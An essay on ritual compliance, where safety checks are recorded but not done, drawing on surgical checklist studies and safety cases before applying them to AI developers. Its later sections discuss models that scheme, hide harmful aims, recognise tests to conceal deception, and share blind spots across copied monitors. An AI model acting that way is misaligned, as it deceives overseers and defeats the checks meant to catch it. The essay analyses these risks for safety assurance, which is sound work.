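In ritual compliance, people go through the motions of a practice or record it as done without doing it. For example, a nurse ticks the box for "identity confirmed" although nobody has asked the patient's name, or a surgeon reads out the questions while the rest of the team unpacks instruments. Observers can confuse ritual compliance with fraud, the failure of a good practice carried out in earnest, or what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

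Fraud is deception for gain. Ritual compliance also produces false records, but colleagues usually know about them and regard them as a normal way to get through the day. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations, found that when a firm's units respond to outside pressure without coordination, a gap between policy and practice may be intentional or may emerge without anyone intending it. The line between ritual compliance and fraud is blurred, because professional rules can treat a false record as misconduct whatever the motive.

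An honest failure happens when people do everything the practice requires and harm follows anyway. For example, a surgical team might carefully check a scan to confirm which kidney to remove, when the X-ray department has labelled the scan the wrong way round. Taking the checklist more seriously would not help, because the fault lies in the labelling.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joint, and in the original design no hot gas should have damaged them. Engineers first found a scorched ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material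 and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each safe return made further damage easier to accept. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer recommended waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove that cold made the joint unsafe, NASA managers challenged them, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the recommendation.

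Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures for reviewing risk. Engineers examined the rings but gradually came to tolerate more damage. In ritual compliance, by contrast, staff record an examination that nobody carried out. The two problems can occur together when staff skip a check so often that they no longer think of it as skipping.

### Two kinds of decoupling

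Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work "decoupling". In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. These structures may fit the actual work badly, so organisations keep the two apart. Managers then avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". On this account, decoupling lasts partly because it is useful to the organisation.

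Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling. They consider a second kind, means–ends decoupling, more common and more consequential. Growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies require, but people may follow a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. The ferry company whose crews honestly completed a checklist with no item on lashing down lorries had this problem. Where it is hard to tell whether the means serve the end, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to build ever more complicated internal structures, keep reforming themselves, and often divert resources from their main goals.

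A hospital whose teams skip a good checklist needs to get them to use it. If the teams already use the checklist faithfully but it is useless, the hospital needs a different one, and stricter enforcement would only waste more of the staff's time.

### Eight hospitals

The WHO checklist has 19 items and calls for three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the place where the surgeon will cut, and check that a pulse oximeter is working. Before the first incision, team members introduce themselves by name and role, the surgeon describes any difficult steps, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles and sponges and labelled any specimen. The team then discusses any faulty equipment and any concerns about the patient's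 recovery.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. A trained data collector at each hospital followed surgical patients for up to 30 days of their stay, first without the checklist and then with it. Between the two periods, the researchers told each hospital where its care was deficient. A local investigator then introduced the checklist with management's support and adapted it to the way the hospital worked. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third.

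The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, which suggests that the checklist changed what teams did. But at one hospital in a rich country, staff already completed all six steps for 94% of patients, and complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though that share did not change. Better teamwork could explain the drop, since the researchers could not measure how well teams carried out the introductions and briefings. So could the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know that someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that results were no different when an observer was in the room, but every team knew about the study.

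The study had no comparison group. The researchers kept it to less than a year to limit the effect of any long-term trend, and they thought a trend alone was unlikely to produce so large a change.

### The Ontario mandate

The Canadian province of Ontario soon provided a much larger test. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the percentage of operations in which staff used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked every surgical hospital in the province when it had introduced its checklist, and had usable data from 101. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the checklist was introduced with a three-month period beginning three months after.

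| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients after the checklist | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Chance could explain both Ontario changes. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist, and three had significantly more. Hospitals that adopted it early, perhaps out of enthusiasm, did no better than those that waited for the mandate. Yet the hospitals reported 92% use of the checklist in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape, who wrote the editorial published with the study, doubted those figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

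The Ontario data make an effect of the original size unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which excludes a halving but not a modest benefit. If the observed fall in deaths was real and the checklist caused it, there were about 64 fewer deaths among the patients treated afterwards. Trends over time are unlikely to have hidden a larger benefit, because surgical death rates tend to fall, which would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

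### Why the results differ

The lead researchers later debated this in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (*BMJ*, 2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had developed and tested the checklist, objected that Urbach had measured outcomes too soon and had included many minor operations, such as eye surgery, in which patients rarely die. Both objections are weak. Longer study periods gave similar results, and among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a proportional drop no larger than that among all patients.

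Haynes and Gawande's argument about implementation is stronger. Almost all the Ontario hospitals offered some kind of education or special programme, but the province required no formal team training. Scotland gave its hospitals careful support, and deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during its national safety programme. Deaths among patients who did not have operations showed no similar change. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training cut deaths by 22%, while other hospitals in the state did not improve.

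David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that such comparisons single out the hospitals that succeeded. South Carolina as a whole showed no effect, and hospitals that finish a demanding programme probably differ from the rest in other ways. Results from a Dutch hospital show how misleading this selection can be. After the hospital introduced the checklist, patients whose teams completed the whole list had far lower odds of dying than patients in the period before, but patients whose teams did not complete it had 57% higher odds. Failing to complete the checklist cannot explain that increase, because nobody had used it in the earlier period. Teams were presumably less likely to finish the list when a patient was already in serious trouble.

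Selection bias is less likely to explain the Scottish result because the programme was national, but the programme included more than the checklist. By 2019, only one randomised trial of the checklist had been published, and it covered two hospitals. In that trial, complications fell but deaths did not fall significantly, and critics pointed out that the analysis excluded patients whose teams had not complied.

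Haynes's original estimate was probably too high for hospitals that already took most of the listed precautions, but a smaller benefit remains plausible where teams really use the checklist. The outcome data from Ontario can't settle whether that benefit exists, because they are compatible with both kinds of decoupling. Teams may have skipped the checklist, or they may have used it properly to little effect. Researchers can distinguish the two only by observing what teams do.

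### What observers saw

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) reviewed video and sound from 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. The teams addressed 47% of the checklist items aloud at the right time, but the patients' electronic records showed 89% as complete. The teams held no closing check in nine of the operations, while the records showed only about three omissions. The researchers counted any item that nobody mentioned aloud as missed, so they may have overlooked some silent checks. But the staff had agreed to the recording and may have been more careful than usual.

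Canadian clinicians described much the same thing in early 2011, soon after Ontario's mandate began. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists from eight provinces. Most said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. One Ontario surgeon explained that a nurse who didn't mark it complete would have to tell a manager why the operation had gone ahead. More than 900 clinicians were invited, so those who took part may have had unusually strong opinions.

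*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) describes meaningless records at an African university hospital. A nurse there ticked the box for a correctly labelled specimen while the specimen was still inside the patient. The hospital had no pens for marking the skin, yet its forms always recorded that the surgeon had marked the site.

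### Inside one Canadian hospital

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, studied how such records are produced. They spent 185 hours watching 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario, interviewed staff and surveyed operating teams. The fieldwork ran from 2017 to 2019, seven to nine years after the reporting requirement began.

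The process began with the ministry, which wanted to know what percentage of operations used the checklist. Funding depended partly on such figures, but nobody audited them. The hospital took its figure from a form in the electronic patient record, where a few tick boxes represented the whole checklist. Managers had set a goal of completing 100% of patient records accurately.

The circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and keeps the records during an operation, was responsible for filling in the form. Surgeons generally led the checklist, and nurses had no power to make them do it properly. Some staff described surgeons as rude or hostile. In the 51 operations, the researchers never saw a surgeon pause to make sure the nurse could keep track of the list.

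Nurses ticked "yes" because both alternatives were difficult. In principle they could answer "no", but most did not consider this workable, and some believed that the system would not accept it. If they left the box blank, the system generated an error report, which went to whoever had finished the record, even if that nurse had not been in the room for the step. The report might arrive three weeks later, when nobody could remember what had happened. One nurse said that a surgeon, if asked, would simply insist that the team had done the step.

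The closing discussion, or debrief, came at the busiest moment, when colleagues were leaving and the next patient was waiting. To record it, the nurse had to go back to a part of the record that a colleague might have filled in hours before. Nurses learned to avoid this by ticking every box early, while the page was open. A researcher saw one form with every box ticked while the patient was still going under the anaesthetic. Nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs", yet the debrief box was always ticked on the forms they showed the researchers.

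One nurse said that managers had tried to discipline staff for this but could not, because the computer system itself did not meet the nursing regulator's record-keeping standards. None of this surprised the clinicians on the research team.

The ministry received its percentage, the hospital met its target, and surgeons saved a few minutes, all without anyone having to set out to deceive. Nurses avoided the error reports at some risk to themselves, since falsifying a patient's record is professional misconduct. Facey and colleagues call this a moral hazard, an insurance term for situations in which people take risks and others bear the consequences. They studied one hospital, mainly from the nurses' point of view, and did not measure whether patients were harmed. Their suggested remedies include recording each stage separately as it happens. They also suggest that hospitals stop requiring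 nurses to record the checklist and that the province stop requiring reports on it.

### How a record displaces a practice

A safety practice can turn into a ritual wherever someone far from the work asks for proof that it was done. The proof has to be easy to collect, so it is a tick, a signature or a percentage. Producing it takes seconds, whereas the practice takes minutes and needs other people's cooperation. If the person who keeps the record cannot make those people cooperate, and gets into trouble for writing "not done", the easiest option is to falsify the record. Managers who see nearly perfect figures then have little reason to check whether the practice is being followed.

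A little algebra shows how quickly the figures lose their meaning. Let *c* be the share of operations in which the team really uses the checklist, and *q* the share of omissions that the nurse records as omissions. If nurses always record real use correctly, then:

reported use = 1 − *q* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose teams use the checklist properly in only half of all operations and nurses admit to one omission in 25. Reported use is then 1 − 0.04 × 0.5, or 98%, the level that Ontario's hospitals reported. If nurses never admit an omission, reported use stays at 100% even when a hospital raises its proper use from 50% to 90%.

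Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to protect their formal structures by avoiding inspection. Ontario's hospitals were monitored heavily, but the monitoring covered only the form. More pressure of that kind would make an honest "no" harder to give and so reduce *q*, which would improve the figures without changing the care. Auditors who check only that documents exist can have this effect, as can regulators who accept a safety case without questioning the argument in it.

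Staff can also adapt a practice in ways that remove what makes it effective. Most of the clinicians Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed said their hospitals had changed the checklist considerably, often to suit existing routines, and some of the changes removed the moments when the whole team would have talked. This complicates Macrae and Stewart's advice to reinvent borrowed tools, because people who don't know which part of a tool makes it effective may leave that part out.

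Some practices are much harder to fake. A pulse oximeter takes its reading from the patient's blood, and a gas connector has no box that staff could tick in advance. Reading a checklist aloud gives some of the same protection, because everyone present can hear whether it happened. In the two British hospitals that Aveling and colleagues observed, staff read the checks out in front of the team and used the list in every operation the researchers saw. Some people were distracted, and the closing check was often rushed, but staff counted the equipment very thoroughly. At the African hospital, where a nurse usually filled in the form alone and in silence, the form matched what staff had actually done far less closely. That hospital also lacked staff and basic supplies, so silence was not the only difference.

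### When an imperfect routine is worth keeping

A routine can be worth keeping even when people perform it without much thought. One British anaesthetist told Aveling and colleagues that staff do most of the things on the checklist anyway, but that every now and then someone forgets to check which leg to operate on. A check for such a rare mistake will almost always find nothing, and will feel pointless to the people doing it. If they keep doing it anyway, they have a chance to catch the mistake when it happens.

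A weak rule can also be a first step towards a stronger one, as Harvard's anaesthetists intended their first monitoring standards to be. Urbach and Dimick have doubts about the death rates, but they want hospitals to keep using the surgical checklist because it improves teamwork and involves nurses more.

Partial use may also bring benefits. At one of Haynes's eight hospitals, no patient received all six measured safety steps, before or after the hospital introduced the checklist. But the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. In Madagascar, White, Baxter and colleagues (2018, *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation*) gave operating teams in 21 hospitals a three-day course and donated pulse oximeters. None of the hospitals had routinely counted needles, sponges or instruments before. Three to four months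 later, 70% of the staff who answered a questionnaire said they always counted sponges. However, these are self-reports, and for most of the individual safety steps, staff who said they used the checklist more were not significantly more likely to report doing the step.

In each of these cases, people performed at least part of the practice on real patients, and the defence depends mainly on that. A team that mumbles through the questions still has a habit that a new surgeon or a frightening near miss could revive. Teams don't build that habit by ticking the box in advance. The records also have to stay accurate, because a hospital that believes its debriefs already happen will not try to improve them.

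Time alone does not seem to fix a hollow routine. Ontario's requirement had been in place for at least seven years when Facey and colleagues began observing, and debriefs were still rare. At the African hospital, the researchers' presence increased use of the checklist from a few operations to all of them within two weeks, but staff filled it in no more completely than before. Gillespie and Marshall (2015), in *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that surgical checklists last longer where doctors lead their introduction and staff help to adapt them. The studies that checked whether use continued followed it for a year at most, so they provide little evidence on whether a hollow routine improves later. Anyone who defends a hollow routine as a first step should be able to name the next step and who is responsible for it.

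### Signs that an outsider can check

The surgical evidence suggests several ways to tell a working practice from a ritual. They apply to any organisation that keeps records of its safety work.

| What to examine | Working practice | Ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable entries | Some records say "not done" or "failed" | Almost every record is favourable |
| Timing | Entries match the time of the work | Staff make entries beforehand, or in batches long afterwards |
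| The person who signs | Did the work, or can insist on it | Has no authority over those who do it |
| Response to a bad entry | Someone deals with the underlying problem | Someone asks for a corrected form |
| Effect on decisions | Staff can point to work that they delayed, changed or cancelled | Nobody can name a decision that came out differently |
| Direct observation | Roughly agrees with the records | Shows much less than the records, or has never taken place |
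| What staff describe | The hazard, and how the check would catch it | How to complete the form |

At an AI developer, an outsider might examine the release of a model and the report that staff tested it for dangerous capabilities. With access to the dates, the outsider could check whether the tests finished before managers decided to release the model. Interviews could establish whether the person who approved the report had the power to refuse approval, and what happened the last time a test result was bad.

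None of these signs is conclusive. Nearly perfect figures can be accurate. Staff at one of the hospitals Haynes studied used a pulse oximeter on every patient in the study. If a check never changes a decision, the check may be empty, or the hazard may be rare. One way to find out is to plant a fault and see whether anybody catches it. A hospital could do this in a simulator, with a consent form that names the wrong leg. An AI developer could give its testers a model with a known dangerous ability, without telling them about the ability, and see whether their report mentions it.

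## Does the practice fit a hazard that is understood?

A practice fits a hazard when it acts on a known cause of harm, in work stable enough for the practice to apply. A hospital can plant a fault to test its staff only if somebody has already thought of that fault. Similarly, whoever writes a checklist has to know how the harm happens, and the work has to stay similar enough from day to day for the listed steps to keep making sense.

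Harvard's rule about ventilator alarms met both parts of this definition, because a disconnected hose was a known danger and anaesthetists used much the same hoses on every patient. The ferry company's checklist failed the first part because it had no item on loose lorries.

### Fit and resemblance

A safety practice can fit badly even within a single industry, yet people who propose borrowing one often start from a resemblance between two industries, such as complex technology or the potential to kill many people. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Britain then required a safety case for every offshore installation, including drilling rigs. In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a study by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety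 Executive, managers of drilling companies complained that the rules were a response to a disaster on a production platform, and they doubted that the rules had much to do with drilling.

The managers may have misjudged their own hazards. In 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. But the managers were right to ask whether the rules dealt with the ways a drilling rig can go wrong.

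Very different industries can also share a hazard. A bank vault and an AI developer's servers both hold something that one dishonest employee could take, so requiring two people to approve access suits both.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The safety case is a good test of fit because it requires an organisation to write down what could go wrong and why it won't. If nobody understands the hazard, that should be apparent from the document. A safety case consists mainly of a claim about safety, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

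In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) begins a safety case for an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The engineers first define which pump they mean, what counts as routine use, and what counts as adequately safe. The pump is adequately safe if they have made the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British standard, an operator keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The engineers then take the three known hazards one by one: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

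Suppose they continue with the first hazard as follows:

- **Claim:** The pump will not push a patient's blood sugar below the safe minimum.
- **Argument:** Blood sugar falls too low if the pump delivers too much insulin. Software limits the dose, and a separate valve closes if the software fails.
- **Evidence:** Test results for the software and the valve, and fault reports from pumps already in use.

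Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge such a case. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that one of these pumps gave an overdose. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the engineers tested the valve with water, and insulin turns out to clog it, the pump may still be safe, but the tests no longer show that it is. Hawkins wants developers to look for both kinds each time they add a layer to the argument, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook signs that it isn't.

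### From Windscale to the North Sea

Safety cases grew out of accidents. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in north-west England. Safety cases later became a standard condition of British nuclear licences. Chemical plants had to produce similar reports from 1984, after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people and an accident at Seveso in Italy led to European legislation. The offshore industry followed after Piper Alpha.

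Wilkinson (2002), an official who worked on offshore safety in Australia, argues in *Safety Cases* that most of the benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it. While writing the safety case for a 1970s platform, one operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves. A break there could have been disastrous, and the operator spent about £6 million on modifications. Preparing a safety case can therefore uncover hazards as well as document them, at least when engineers already understand the physics of the plant.

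That understanding also lets operators put numbers on risk:

expected deaths per year = number of workers × each worker's annual risk of death

One platform that HSE examined had 155 people aboard at a time, or 310 workers counting those on leave. Its operator estimated each worker's risk of death at 3.9 in 1,000 a year, which gives about 1.2 expected deaths a year. Planned improvements would reduce the risk to 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 deaths a year. Across 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%, mostly from three old platforms. These figures were the operators' predictions, not counts of actual deaths. HSE acknowledged that operators had commercial reasons for some of the work and would have done part of it anyway.

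Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in a later paper also called *Safety Cases*, found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money. They add that this does not show safety cases to be ineffective. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer and a leading critic of the method, has pointed to much higher accident rates in some industries that use it, such as offshore oil (quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*). But governments usually require safety cases in industries that are already dangerous, so differences in accident rates between industries are weak evidence about the method.

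### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct inside the fuselage, most likely after an overflow during mid-air refuelling. The designers had put fuel and hot pipes close together in about 1969, and later modifications increased the danger.

The aircraft had a recent safety case, which its manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared between 2001 and 2005 to find dangers of this kind. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

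The safety case did list the hazard, as H73. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems never assessed it properly and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". The company left 40% of the hazards open, then gave the ministry's team the impression that the work was complete. The team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. All this rested on a general assumption that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe anyway.

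The safety case fitted the hazard well, because any engineer knows what happens when fuel meets a pipe at 400 degrees, and the layout of the aircraft had not changed for years. It failed because it was implemented badly, as the checks in Ontario's operating theatres were when staff only ticked the boxes, so a practice can fit its hazard and still fail.

In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave listed twelve common faults in military safety cases. Some had to do with paperwork, such as excessive length, obscure language and documents nobody opened again. Others made it harder to see the hazards. Safety cases gave trivial dangers as much space as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Their writers also set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking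 what might make it unsafe. The crews and engineers who worked on the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start from the dangers. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, although some researchers have since revived it for AI.

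### The argument that most practices will not transfer

In 2022 a writer called Raemon posted *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. The post collected rough notes on organisations that run dangerous and complex operations with few accidents, such as air traffic control, and asked whether AI companies could learn from them. One reply predicted that most of the lessons would fail to transfer. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

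1. Borrowed practices such as checklists work where people already know how things go wrong.
2. People don't yet know how advanced AI will go wrong.
3. AI companies that copy these practices will therefore end up with symbolic actions, and their staff will get used to cutting corners.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a related conclusion in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a serious mistake to reject other professions' safety practices. Byrnes had worked for several years at an engineering firm where colleagues built parts for nuclear missiles and for a probe that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere.

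Those colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do, and how much heat, vibration and radiation it had to withstand. They also had a detailed theory of how it worked. They compared test measurements with the theory's predictions, so even a test that a part passed could show that they had misunderstood something. Byrnes contrasts this with an AGI that founds and runs a company on its own. It would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify in advance what it should do in each situation.

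Byrnes still thinks AI developers should meet the engineers' standards. AGI would have to behave well the first time it had a real chance to take power from people, just as the solar probe had to work the first time it entered the Sun's atmosphere. He considers deep understanding and careful testing the minimum for such a task, but he doesn't know how to apply them to AGI, and he thinks AI companies lack the ability, the culture and the time to do so.

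One commenter thought developers could aim for a narrower goal, such as making a model 99.99% reliable against certain kinds of attack. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Another commenter pointed out that a data centre would run many copies of a model, and that engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. That works best when the parts fail independently. If three separate checkers each miss 1% of problems at random, all three will miss about one problem in a million. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same 1%.

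### Does a practice need a known hazard?

The first step of the argument holds for finished procedures, which need a known hazard, but not for methods of investigation. In anaesthesia, Cooper's team borrowed a way of finding hazards that nobody had yet mapped. The operator that discovered that shutdown valves were missing also learned about a hazard by using a borrowed method.

However, anaesthetists could recognise a loose hose. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, explains why this matters. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that warns against building superintelligent AI.) Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice during normal work, from hidden ones, which they don't. A driver notices a flat tyre almost at once but may not find out about a flat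 spare until it is needed. In a refinery, a valve stuck open may cause no trouble until someone urgently has to close it.

AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones. They sometimes test a model by giving it a tempting chance to deceive them. If it does, they can see the failure. If they then train it to pass such tests, it may stop deceiving people, or it may get better at recognising tests and hiding what it does. Interviews like Cooper's would not reveal the hidden deception, because nobody would have seen anything go wrong. Anaesthesia is therefore a good precedent for studying AI failures that people can see, but a weak one for studying failures that a model conceals.

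The second step of the argument holds for only some AI hazards. Developers know a great deal about how users get around a model's safeguards with prompts, because users do it often. They know much less about whether a model has aims of its own and how it would act on them if it became far more capable.

Experience in aviation suggests that the lack of understanding is a serious obstacle. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how engineers develop a critical system such as an autopilot. They describe its surroundings, state what it must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the requirements, and make the overall argument in a safety case. The paper reports that investigators have traced every accident involving a modern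 aircraft to safety requirements that failed to cover some hazard, and none to a failure of verification. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the possible failure of a single sensor.

Even experienced engineers working on well-understood machines have most trouble with hazards they overlook. This problem is worse for a developer of general-purpose AI, which doesn't know where its customers will use the model. The developer also has trouble with verification, which aviation has largely mastered, because nobody can explain in detail how a trained model produces its answers. A company that builds one product on top of the model, such as an assistant for booking train tickets, has a much easier job because it at least knows who will use the product and for what.

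Poor understanding does not automatically lead to symbolic action. A developer that can't support a claim could leave it unsupported and delay the release. The Nimrod's file accurately marked H73 as open, but people treated the open entry as finished work. A badly fitting practice is most likely to become a ritual when an organisation needs a favourable document regardless of the facts.

### Safety cases for AI models

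Since 2024, researchers have written a good deal about what a safety case for a frontier model might look like. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made the subject part of its research programme, and its staff have published several outlines. A developer can make at least three arguments for safety: that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, and that it has no harmful aims.

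Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, found basic problems in this work. One outline gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Researchers also disagree about what the hazards are. One influential proposal covers only disasters that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard from the start, or only once it could do that much damage. AI developers still have to agree on a list of hazards like the three that the insulin pump's engineers worked from.

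Feakins and colleagues offer their own outline, which covers deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims, and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, they call for evidence from training, release and later use. The outline shows how to organise an argument, but they have not tried it on a real model.

It is hard to support a claim about a model's aims. OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, for example, reported that a training method could cut scheming, or covert misbehaviour, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues read this as an implicit argument that the method reduced risk. That argument can be undercut, because the drop alone doesn't show whether the model learned to misbehave less or to recognise the tests more often.

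Even perfect results leave a lot of room for failure. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of tasks, and testers run *n* tests without seeing any misbehaviour. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 10,000 clean tests, a model could still misbehave in as many as 3 in 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million tasks a day would misbehave 30,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real tasks and that the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises tests would break the second assumption, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

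Developers have published some of the material that a safety case needs. Anthropic released sketches of possible components in 2024, and several companies publish system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a complete argument because they reach a conclusion about overall risk. The company concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend. In an October 2026 review, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited.

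If that is the main reason, the conclusion rests on what the model cannot do and will weaken as models improve. An oil platform's safety case can stay broadly valid for years if the operator maintains the equipment, but this argument may not hold for the next model. Anthropic would then have to rely more on its safeguards or on what it knows about the model's aims. According to the MIRI essay, no leading developer was known to have published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions, though refineries routinely prepare such estimates for their own managers.

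### Which practices fit?

AI developers best meet the condition of fit in information security. Much of the job is to stop people from stealing a model, which is a large file on computers that the company controls. Security staff know the usual routes: stolen passwords, outdated software, and employees with more access than they need. They can restrict access, keep logs, and hire outsiders to attempt a theft. The fit is good but not permanent, because attackers adapt and models can now find previously unknown software flaws.

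Arguments that a model has no harmful aims meet this condition least well. Developers can't yet inspect a model's aims reliably, and they lack confirmed examples, at the scale that matters, of models with and without hidden aims from which to learn the difference. They can train a small model to hide an aim and see whether investigators find it, much as a hospital plants a fault. But an aim that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

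The other practices fall in between:

| Practice | Hazard | Fit as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Someone steals or tampers with a model | Good, though attackers' methods change |
| Red-teaming against misuse | Users talk a model out of its safeguards | Good for known tricks, partial for new ones |
| Capability thresholds in safety frameworks | A model gives people dangerous abilities | Partial |
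| Incident reporting | Failures that someone notices | Good for evident failures, poor for hidden ones |
| Safety case based on inability | A model is capable of causing a disaster | Partial, and weaker with each more capable model |
| Safety case based on the model's aims | A model works against its developers | Poor |
| Outside audit | A developer's safety claims are wrong | Depends on the claim |

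Capability thresholds fit only partly, because the chain from a test score to actual harm is long. Biologists can say which steps in making a weapon are difficult, and testers can check whether a model explains them correctly. It is harder to predict what a novice would manage in a laboratory with the model's help. Feakins and colleagues compare developers' safety levels with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for industrial equipment, which specify how much a protective system must reduce a risk. The industrial levels are usually based on published standards, whereas AI developers mostly define their own levels and can redefine them when a model gets close to one.

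Of these practices, incident reporting requires the least prior knowledge of hazards, so it most resembles what anaesthesia borrowed. It would also help the other practices fit better, since each investigated report can add to the list of known hazards.

What an outside audit can establish depends on the claim the auditor checks. To confirm that a company restricts access to its models, an auditor can read logs and test the access controls. If the company claims that its model has no harmful aims, the auditor can confirm that staff ran the tests and reported the results honestly. But the auditor has no better way than the developer of answering the scientific question of whether those tests would have exposed a harmful aim.

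## Can anyone see whether the practice works?

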